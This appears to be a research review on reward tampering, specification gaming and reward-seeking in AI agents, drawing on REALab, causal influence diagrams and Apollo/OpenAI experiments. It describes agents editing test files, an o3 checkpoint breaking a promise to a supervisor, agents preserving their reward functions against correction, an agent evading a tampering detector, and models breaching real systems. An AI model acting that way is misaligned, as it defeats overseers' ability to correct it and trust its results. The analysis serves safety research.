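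Kumar and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in a task that involved collecting apples. A standard reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them around. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the registers alone. A third agent, which chose each action to maximise a rating of that single action, collected apples as intended until it came close to a register, and then picked the register up. The difference came from the type of feedback and how each agent used it, not from what the agents could reach, since all three could reach the registers. Proposals such as decoupled approval also change the feedback and how the agent uses it.

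Researchers using the platform can measure corruption precisely, as the difference between the number the system wrote to a register and the number it later read there. Yet Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions the mechanism needs. A register may move because the agent was exploring at random, or because something else knocked it. They recommend comparing both the corruption and the agent's task performance with those of a baseline agent.

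Even the measure of corruption depends on a boundary drawn beforehand. Kumar and colleagues set specification gaming aside by assuming that the feedback is accurate when it leaves the provider, and they attribute any later discrepancy to corruption. They accept that this division is often imperfect outside a simulator. For example, a personal assistant that magnifies its user's screen mainly changes the user's working environment. But if the user rates the assistant in an on-screen survey, and the magnification makes some of the questions harder to notice, the assistant has also changed the feedback.

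### Doing the task also changes the reward

The greatest difficulty for any criterion based on influence is that an agent is supposed to influence its reward, because it learns from how its actions affect that reward. In the coding example, the honest program and the edited test file both lie on causal paths to the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages an economy and earns reward partly for a low reported unemployment rate. It could lower the reported rate by helping to create jobs or by influencing how the surveys count the unemployed, and it may have a strong incentive to do either.

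The word "arbitrarily" in Sutton and Barto's rule does not by itself distinguish an agent that rewrites its tests from one that programs well. An agent that can rewrite its tests can give itself any score from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, which seems to be the kind of control the rule forbids. But a sufficiently good programmer has the same control, since it can write a program that passes as many tests as it likes. The important difference is that the first agent can choose its score regardless of how good its program is. We can only describe the difference that way if somebody has already decided that the program is the task and the test file is the measurement.

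In some settings the two kinds of influence are hard to separate even in practice. Kumar and colleagues observe that accidental tampering is difficult to avoid when the agent has to handle parts of the feedback mechanism to do its job. A robot that moves boxes seldom needs to affect the person who rates it, but an assistant that talks to its supervisor all day affects the supervisor's opinions with almost every sentence, and many of those effects are the service it is supposed to provide.

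### A boundary that moves with capability

In a video game, it is easy to tell what the player can influence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a player, Alexei, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. Another character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect, has no well-defined input and output channels, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. An AI system that runs on a company's computers is more like Emmy. The grading server, the network that connects it and the people who maintain it are part of the same physical world as the agent, so the agent could in principle influence nearly every step between its work and its reward.

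What an agent can influence in practice depends on how capable it is. Kumar and colleagues regard many deployments as secure because the agent's actions are clearly separate from the feedback mechanism, as when a robot works in a different place from the machines that calculate its reward. They also expect tampering to become more likely as agents improve, because more capable agents can more easily discover ways to tamper and recognise when tampering is worthwhile. An agent's reach also depends on the kind of actions it can take. If it gives high-level instructions to other programs, a single instruction may trigger a long sequence of steps that the agent could never have found by trying them individually.

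Taken literally, this rule has the strange result that the better a model is at breaking into its grader, the less of its behaviour counts as tampering. Suppose a company keeps its tests on a locked server. An older model can't get in, so a diagram drawn for that model puts the tests in the reward process. A newer model finds a flaw in the server's login and rewrites the tests. Under the older diagram, this is reward tampering. But the newer model could reach the server all along, so a diagram drawn for it puts the tests in the task environment, and the same edit counts as specification gaming.

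One fix is to define reach by permissions instead of abilities. The tests would then stay in the reward process for both models, because the company gave neither of them access, and tampering would mean using a route that nobody had permitted. Permissions are also easy to inspect, but they can be granted carelessly. The company in the running example gave its agent write access to the test file, perhaps without thinking about it, so the agent's edit would not count as tampering under this definition.

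Designers can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during simulated hacking exercises. The models' prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but Anthropic found that it assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network.

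### Improper paths

Defenders of the principle can reply that the criterion should be how the agent influences its reward, not whether it can. The agent is permitted to affect its reward through some causal paths, and tampering is influence along any other path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops a training objective that leaves out influence through "delicate" parts of the state, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. The objective builds on techniques that medical researchers use to measure an effect through only some causal paths.

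In the coding example, the calculation scores the program the agent actually wrote, using the test file as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The score is 0.6, so the agent gains no reward by editing the file, though it can still do so.

The same calculation also works in reverse, by running the test file that the agent actually left behind on the program as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. That program is empty and passes none of the original tests. An agent that rewrites all ten tests so that anything passes now receives 1.0, and an agent that writes excellent software receives nothing. Nobody would want this objective, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out. *Agent Incentives* makes a similar choice when it removes the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original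 preferences. This closes the path through changed opinions and leaves the path through predicted clicks open, for no reason other than what the designers wanted.

A defender could identify improper paths by scoring the agent by the standards in force before it acted, but this rule doesn't fully avoid the question of what the designer intended. Kumar and colleagues suggest such a rule when they define a personal assistant's true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. The rule handles the edited test file without reference to intent. It fails in the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the parameters start the wrong way round and the well-behaved agent visits the user to have them corrected, because that agent would go on earning reward for rocks. To allow the user's correction and forbid the agent's own, the rule needs an exception for authorised changes, which depends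 on the designer's intent.

So "improper" does bring back the designer's intentions, but the company only has to say which paths are closed, not foresee every way an agent might use them. Engineers can then intervene to test whether an agent's reward came through a closed path. Suppose the agent that corrected a defective test wrote a program that meets the written requirements, so it passes nine of the ten original tests and all ten after the correction. Restoring the original file lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.9, which shows that 0.1 of the reward came through the test file. Whether that 0.1 counts as a result of tampering still depends on whether the company meant to close that path to corrections as well as to cheating.

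## The boundary as what the agent's learned goal refers to

A third way to draw the reward boundary depends on the agent's goal, whereas we can find out what a company intended and which permissions it granted without knowing that goal. On this view, the reward process begins just after the variable that the agent actually pursues. That variable and its causes belong to the task, and whatever measures or records it afterwards belongs to the reward process.

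Different agents in the same workspace can then have different boundaries. If the coding agent pursues working programs, its reward process begins with the test runner and includes the test file. If it pursues passing tests, the test file is one of the causes of that outcome, so the file belongs to the task and the reward process begins with the grading code. If it pursues a high logged number, the reward process contains only the weight update. An agent "pursues" a variable here if it would act differently if doing so did more to raise that variable. Three agents, each with one of these goals, might behave identically in every training run.

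On this view, deliberate tampering is always an indirect means to the agent's goal, which is not how most people use the word. If an agent edits the test file because it wants the tests to pass, it is working on a cause of its goal, so the edit falls on the task side of the boundary and does not count as tampering. For an agent that wants working programs, the test file is on the reward side, but editing it does not make the programs work. The agent might still edit the file if, for example, it expected a low score to lead the company to replace it with an agent that wrote worse programs.

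Defenders can reply that the boundary is useful for its predictions, even if the vocabulary has to change. If engineers know which variable an agent pursues, they know which parts of the machinery it has a reason to interfere with, including parts it can't reach yet. They couldn't learn this from the designer's intentions or the agent's current permissions. But the reply holds only if a trained agent pursues some particular variable and engineers can find out which.

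### Mechanism variables and terminal edges

What an agent achieves is poor evidence of its goal. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow perfectly, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate defining agents as, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The paper turns this definition into a formal test that identifies an agent's decisions and the variables those decisions are meant to increase.

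Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned the odds therefore goes right.

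An ordinary causal diagram of this problem has three nodes: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each node a mechanism variable, which specifies how the node depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for the position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice.

Suppose experimenters change q from 0.9 to 0.1 and let the mouse learn over many trials. Going right would then yield cheese only 30% of the time, so the mouse learns to go left. Because its policy responded to the change in q, Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from that mechanism to the mechanism for the choice. Changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 also makes the mouse switch sides, so they draw an arrow from the position's mechanism too. The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change, because if the experimenters moved the cheese in a single trial after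 learning had finished, the mouse would go right as before.

The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a way to get it. To detect this difference, Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from everything downstream and check whether the policy still responds to changes in its mechanism. Cutting off the mouse's position gives it the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from the position's mechanism disappears. Nothing in the diagram is downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut and the arrow from its mechanism remains. An arrow that remains is a terminal edge, which runs from a utility's mechanism to a decision's mechanism. The definition also requires the response to stop once the decision no longer affects anything, which excludes policies that change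 for reasons unrelated to their consequences.

The same test applies to the link between the coding agent's test report and the logged number. Suppose the agent has to write a program that prints dates and can put either the day or the month first. The test runner reports 1 for the format it accepts and 0 for the other. One agent pursues a good report and another a high logged number. The table shows the format each would choose if it had time to adapt to the setup, assuming an agent with nothing to gain either way puts the day first.

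| Format the runner accepts | Logged number | Agent that pursues the report | Agent that pursues the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day first | Same as the report | Day first | Day first |
| Month first | Same as the report | Month first | Month first |
| Day first | 1 minus the report | Day first | Month first |
| Day first | Always 0.5 | Day first | Day first |
| Month first | Always 0.5 | Month first | Day first |

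When the log copies the report, both agents follow the test runner, so there is an arrow from the report's mechanism for both. Fixing the log at 0.5 stops the report from affecting anything downstream. Only the agent that pursues the report still follows the runner, so for that agent the arrow is a terminal edge and the report is the utility. Reversing the log makes only the other agent switch formats. Nothing in this diagram is downstream of the log, so the logged number is that agent's utility. The reward boundary therefore lies between the report and the log for the agent that pursues the report, and after the log for the other agent.

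Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that the agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they choose. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the true utility, its causes can look like utilities.

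### The training process as the agent

The test only identifies something as an agent if it adapts, and a trained model often doesn't. Kenton and colleagues compare such a model to a thermostat. If somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when its design process is included. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy stops changing when training ends.

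So the test identifies what training selects for, which may differ from the trained model's goal. The company in the running example uses the logged number to adjust the model's weights. If the logged number is always 0.5, every program earns the same reward and training favours neither date format. If engineers reverse the logged scores, training favours programs that fail the tests. The test will therefore identify the logged number as the utility whatever goal the model has learned, and anyone who had read the training code could have predicted this result.

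Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a well-known case of goal misgeneralization. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run to the right. If they had retrained it with coins in other places, it would presumably have learned to go to the coins, so the test would have identified the coin as the utility, even though the finished agent was just running right. Goal misgeneralization is the failure for which it would be most useful to know what a learned goal refers to.

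The problem is less severe for language models because they can respond to being told about a change. Kenton and colleagues note that people reliably count as agents under their definition, and that experimenters can easily tell people that the consequences of their actions have changed. A trained language model can also read that its grader now rewards something else and act accordingly without being retrained, so a researcher could run a version of the test on the model itself.

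### The box and the camera

Some researchers doubt that training could ever give an agent enough information to settle on one variable. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes can never separate a message about that goal from what the message refers to. If people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

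Cohen illustrates the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent could model its reward as the number on the box (the "distal" model) or as the number the camera sees (the "proximal" model). The two numbers have always matched, so the agent's past data fit both models equally well.

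The agent could learn more by experimenting. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. The result is consistent with the proximal model because the number reaches the agent only through the camera. Other models are even more proximal, such as one on which the reward is whatever number travels down the wire from the digit-reading program. Experiments of this kind can only move the agent's idea of its goal closer to the agent in the causal chain.

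Cohen sets out five assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would take over its own reward. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising the value of information. It must not initially consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Experiments must require little sacrifice. Finally, the agent must be able to gain enough power to secure its reward against anyone who would interfere.

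These assumptions don't hold everywhere. Cohen expects the plausibility assumption to fail for an agent that plays chess, because "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth and a computer simulating the game. A chess player would also struggle to run the experiment by moving pieces. Both assumptions are more likely to hold for a coding agent, since its work already requires it to understand files, test runners and logs, and it can easily edit some of them.

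One of the interviewers suggests fixing this by holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagines the designers pressing a button whenever a reward is false. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which still fits all the data but is slightly more complicated. Cohen thinks it would be worth investigating whether designers could make this model so complicated that the agent never took it seriously. Replacing the reward with demonstrations leads to a similar ambiguity. An agent that infers people's goals from their recorded actions might conclude that their goal was to get human-like actions entered into the machine.

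If the coding agent's tests are fair and nothing breaks, better programs produce better reports, scores and logged numbers. The training data therefore fit at least four goals, one for each of these, and each goal has its own boundary. An agent of the kind Cohen and colleagues describe would start by spreading probability over those boundaries and, after some experimenting, would favour a boundary close to the log.

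The main objection is that trained models need not resemble this idealised agent. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model can reliably earn reward without representing it internally. The CoastRunners boat kept hitting targets because training had reinforced that behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues decline to call it reward-seeking. There may be no answer to whether the boat's goal was the targets, the points or the reward.

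In the interview, Cohen accepts that a policy could do well at some narrow tasks without working out what it needs to achieve. But he argues that agents doing general work in the world will have to work this out as new situations arise. That seems right about capable agents, and it makes the assumption about forming hypotheses more plausible, but it doesn't show that those agents pursue reward. An agent might work out exactly what its grader rewards and use the answer only as evidence of what its users want.

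### Several targets on one causal graph

A model that pursues reward could be pursuing any of several variables in the causal chain, because "reward" can refer to each of them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses AI systems that value reward for its own sake, and allows the target to be "some component" of the reward process. This is precise enough for asking whether an AI would game its training but too loose to fix a boundary, since the component could be the tests passing, the grader's score or the number that enters the weight update.

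Training may leave the choice open too. In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which uses a causal graph of what follows from an AI's actions. The graph runs from the actions through reward and weight updates to whether the motivation behind those actions still influences the AI in deployment. A motivation is "fit" if the actions it causes tend to preserve that influence. Motivations aimed at different points on the graph can produce the same behaviour during training, and training then selects for them equally.

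Mallen's essay *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) sorts the fittest motivations into three families. Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment or something slightly upstream of it, such as reward. Schemers want influence in deployment for what it will bring them, such as long-term power. "Kludges" are collections of narrower motivations that happen to add up to equally fit behaviour. Something other than fitness, such as a tendency for training to favour simple goals, has to determine which kind of motivation a model ends up with.

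Even the fitness-seekers have several possible targets. Some pursue the total reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Others pursue the return on the action they are taking at the time. In basic reinforcement learning, the return at time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards discounted:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent must choose between a reward of 0.3 now and a reward of 0.5 one step later. The returns are 0.3 and 0.25, so an agent that pursues return takes the 0.3 now, while one that pursues the episode's total reward waits for the 0.5. But the coding agent receives a single reward at the end of its run, which Redwood Research describes as standard practice for language models. Without discounting, every action's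 return equals that reward, so the two kinds of agent behave identically.

Another kind of fitness-seeker wants to be deployed, and would give up reward if that helped it get deployed. Redwood Research also distinguishes the number used to update the weights from the number in the log. An AI that pursued the number used in the update would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that number, even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low, while an AI that pursued the logged number would gain nothing from the bug. In the running example the two numbers are the same, and nothing in normal training would reveal which one a model was pursuing.

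Developers could try to distinguish some of these targets with what Redwood Research calls honest tests. They would give the AI full control over its weights and training process in an isolated container and truthfully tell it so. An AI that cared only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew this might stop the developers from deploying it. One that wanted to be deployed should hold back. However, the AI may not believe the offer, and if developers train against bad results, it may learn to distrust such offers.

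The essay treats all these types as idealisations. Mallen expects real AIs to have less clear-cut motivations, with blurry boundaries between the types. The reward boundary for such an AI would be equally blurred, and a kludge might have no single boundary. After release, the coding agent may no longer have a logged number to raise, and Mallen finds it ambiguous how an AI that pursued only reward would then behave. It might, for example, act as though it were still in training.

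### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested trained models by changing the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Grader" covers the scoring system used in training, graders in later evaluations, and monitors in deployment.

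Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt is unreliable, because a model may suspect a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that. So Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that presented different parties' preferences as fact but never showed an AI acting on them. Most of the preferences were about Python coding style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop.

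Changing one belief at a time did not work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. A model that cared only about its users might similarly treat the grader's preferences as a clue to theirs. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to believe that the grader G preferred a style f and another party D preferred the opposite, ¬f. They fine-tuned a second copy to believe the reverse. With R as the rate at which the model used style f, the grader gap is

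R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The other parties were language model users, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed about list comprehensions. The results were less clear in three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weaker training and to the original model's preference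 for the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever party the grader conflicted with. Its choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks and mixed in others.

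The most striking results concern honesty. To get access for a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
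|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents. Coming to believe that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour most.

Two further models are directly relevant to the coding agent. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. When Højmark and colleagues measured how far these models followed the grader on list comprehensions, the average gap was 86 points for the altered gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. It was 15 points for the altered Kimi K2.5, against 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss-120b result suggests that the model had learned something broader than to edit test files. The Kimi result is weaker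 evidence for the same conclusion.

These experiments provide evidence about where a learned goal lies. A model that follows the grader against its users and developers is not simply trying to do what either of them wants, and on this view its reward boundary lies further along the chain than theirs would. But the measure is relative. Højmark and colleagues compared only four parties and can't rule out a stronger influence they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so one model might have different boundaries in a chat and in a coding task. The evidence that reward-seeking rose during training comes from a single run.

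The method also doesn't distinguish goals from means. A model might follow the grader because it values approval, or because approval protects some other goal from being trained away, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. In the terms of *Discovering Agents*, they changed a mechanism and observed a response, but they did not test whether the response persisted when the grader's verdict had no consequences. Evidence from inside models has a similar limit. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation evidently influenced the model's behaviour, but it would also have done so if the model pursued approval only as a means.

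The experiment also can't show which link in the grading chain a model pursues. If a model believes that the grader prefers list comprehensions, it will expect them to raise the grader's score, the logged number and the value used in the weight update. A model pursuing any of these would switch to comprehensions. To separate the score from the log, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on documents about a faulty pipeline in which the grader gives comprehensions high scores but the system logs them as low, and a second copy on documents in which the grader scores them low but the system logs them as high. If the model pursued the score, the first copy would use comprehensions more than the second, whereas pursuing the log would produce the opposite result.

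Even this might not reveal a goal the model already had. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that models may divide up concepts like "grader", "reward" and "oversight" differently. If the score and the log never differed in training, a model may have learned a single idea of doing well that covers both. Its goal would then not refer specifically to either, and the documents might create the preference researchers were trying to detect.

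## The boundary as the place where a remedy would work

An engineer may know how to stop a model from editing the tests without knowing whether it pursues the grader's score or the logged number. This suggests another rule for drawing the reward boundary, which is to assign each failure to the part of the causal model whose repair would remove it. If rewriting the scoring rule would stop the behaviour, it was specification gaming. If the scoring rule was sound but engineers had to protect the channel that carries the score, or change how the agent learns from it, it was reward tampering. If the rule and the channel were both sound and only different training data would have helped, it was goal misgeneralization.

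Suppose the company makes the coding agent's test file read-only. The honest program earns 0.6, and the agent can earn more only by writing a better program. This repairs the channel without changing the scoring rule, which is still the share of tests passed, so the test file belongs to the reward process. The robot that flipped a red block over instead of stacking it needs a different repair. Protecting its sensors would not help, because they correctly measured the height of the block's bottom face. The designers have to reward something else, so the failure is gaming.

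This principle is attractive partly because engineers can try a repair and run the agent again. They don't have to reconstruct what the company intended or find out what the model has learned to pursue.

### Causes as things people can put right

Every event depends on many conditions, yet people usually call only one or two of them causes. Philosophers call this causal selection. R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that the choice depends on what a person can do about the event. In one of his examples, a car skids on a corner and overturns. For the driver, the cause is taking the corner too fast; for the county surveyor, it is the road surface; and for the manufacturer, it is the design of the car. Each selects a condition they could have put right. Collingwood called this the relativity of causes.

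Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask why people need the concept of one particular event causing another, since people can predict and deliberate without it. Hitchcock and Knobe look for an answer in the influence of norms, which cover both what usually happens and what ought to happen. Norms affect which alternatives people consider relevant, and those alternatives shape their causal judgements. Suppose a professor and an administrator each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist none to write down an important message. If only administrators are allowed to take the pens, people see the professor's action as more of a cause than the administrator's, although the problem depended equally on both.

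Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, discusses an explanation that draws on this work: people call a condition the cause when it would be the best target for intervention. A fire may need both dry leaves and a lit match. Where leaves are usually dry, someone who wants a fire should supply the match, and people do tend to call the match the cause.

The coding agent's inflated score also required three things: the agent had to edit the tests, the company had to leave the test file writable, and the grader had to rely on whatever the file contained. Engineers will probably call the write permission the cause if their company normally locks its test files, but they are more likely to pick the grader's reliance on the file if the company's agents routinely write their own tests.

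The explanation does not fit all the evidence about how people select causes. Woodward describes an experiment in which two balls must both get past obstacles to knock a third ball through a gate. When the obstacles stopped both, participants looking for the best way to prevent such failures should have selected the ball that the obstacles stopped more often, but they selected each ball half the time. Woodward also notes that the usual version of the account depends only on how common a condition is, not on how easy it is to change. Lightning is rare but hard to do anything about. These are problems for a theory of how people think, and engineers could still have good reasons to classify failures by their remedies. But they would need to consider how easy a condition is to change as well as how common it is.

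### Taking a variable off the path to reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show how each of several proposed remedies for reward tampering changes the agent's reasons for acting. Most of the remedies remove a sensitive variable from the path between the agent's actions and its reward.

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is current-reward-function optimisation. A standard agent expects its reward at a later time t to come from whatever function is in use at t, so it can gain by changing that function. Under Schmidhuber's proposal, an agent choosing an action at time k scores every possible future with the function in use at k. It maximises

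Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

No action at time k can affect Θ_k, which is already fixed. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the new agent scores plans with the starting values of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The plan that earns a standard agent 3 per step is therefore worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to the new agent, while delivering only the two rocks is worth 2. The new agent gains nothing by changing the parameters.

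The agent's reward function may still change later, however, and its later actions will then serve the new function. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its current function. In the gridworld, it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. Another version of the agent plans as though it would always use its current function. It has no reason to protect that function, so it does not avoid the user, who corrects the parameters, and it gathers the diamond as intended. Neither version has an incentive to install a more generous reward function, but the first has an incentive to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues count both behaviors as tampering, although they have different remedies.

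In direct learning, the agent's reward depends on the intended reward function, which no action can change. The agent treats what the user says or does as evidence about that function, so the diagram no longer includes an implemented reward function. But the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour depends on the intended function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and cannot learn the relationship from data. If the designer specifies it incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

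A counterfactual reward function avoids that difficulty. The agent optimises the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the parameters can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It optimises that reward, so it gains nothing by changing the actual parameters. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

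Two other remedies address input tampering. One is a history-based reward function, which considers everything the agent has observed and done, not just the latest camera image. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, it could reward only an agent that takes one step up, walks right and then stops, so an agent that went to collect fake diamonds would lose its reward. Everitt and colleagues accept that a function that rewards a single policy is not much use, since programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

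Belief-based rewards, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own lens can still correctly believe that no diamond is there, so it gains nothing from the picture. But the reward now depends on how the agent's predictive model represents beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function built for one would score the other's beliefs incorrectly. The agent may therefore have a reason to preserve its predictive model, unless it ignores future changes to the model when it plans.

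| Design principle | What the agent can no longer gain by | What it may still have a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | Installing a more generous function | Preserve the current function against correction |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Influencing future functions | Nothing further, if the assumptions hold |
| Direct learning | Changing the implemented function | Get more information from the user, perhaps forcefully |
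| Counterfactual reward function | Changing the implemented function | Make the actual function more informative about the counterfactual one |
| History-based rewards | Corrupting its input, if the function penalises every way of doing so | Change the reward function itself |
| Belief-based rewards | Making its observations misleading | Preserve its predictive model, or exploit a function that misreads its beliefs |

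The results depend on assumptions that may fail. For example, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

History-based rewards are particularly awkward for the remedy view. They prevent input tampering by changing the scoring rule, without taking any variable off the path, so the view would classify fake diamonds as specification gaming. But belief-based rewards can prevent the same behaviour by changing what the reward function reads, which suggests a fault in the channel. The view more clearly separates reward function tampering from cheating that a scoring rule can punish. A history-based function generally cannot prevent reward function tampering, because once the agent has installed a new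 function, the old one can no longer penalise it.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy that leaves the feedback channel exposed but changes what the agent learns from it. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action in light of its long-term consequences, so it can choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step without planning ahead. At every step, it draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other.

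Suppose, for example, that working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent tampers half the time. The bonus averages 5 whichever action it asks about, so its average feedback is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, and it learns to work.

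The bonus cancels out because it does not depend on the question. Uesato and colleagues write the corrupted feedback as

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

where d is the true approval, k is the action the agent asks about, and c_s is an offset that depends only on the state s. Under this assumption they prove that the expected update for one of their algorithms is the same as it would be without corruption. They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. If the bonus of 10 applied only to questions about tampering, tampering would average 5 and working 1, and the agent would learn to tamper.

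Uesato and colleagues ran the experiment in REALab, the simulated world in which feedback passes through blocks that the agent can move. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which the agent could open by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They used two standard learning algorithms: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly.

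| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on true rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

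Penalizing detected tampering tests whether rewriting the scoring rule would work. On a standard agent that the detector had not seen in training, it fired in 98% of all episodes and missed none of those with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupling worked much better, which supports the idea that tampering and gaming need different remedies.

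However, most of the improvement came before decoupling, when Uesato and colleagues replaced ordinary rewards with approval and stopped the agent from planning ahead. That change affects both the scoring rule and how the agent learns from it. The approval also came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people, and each result averages only two training runs.

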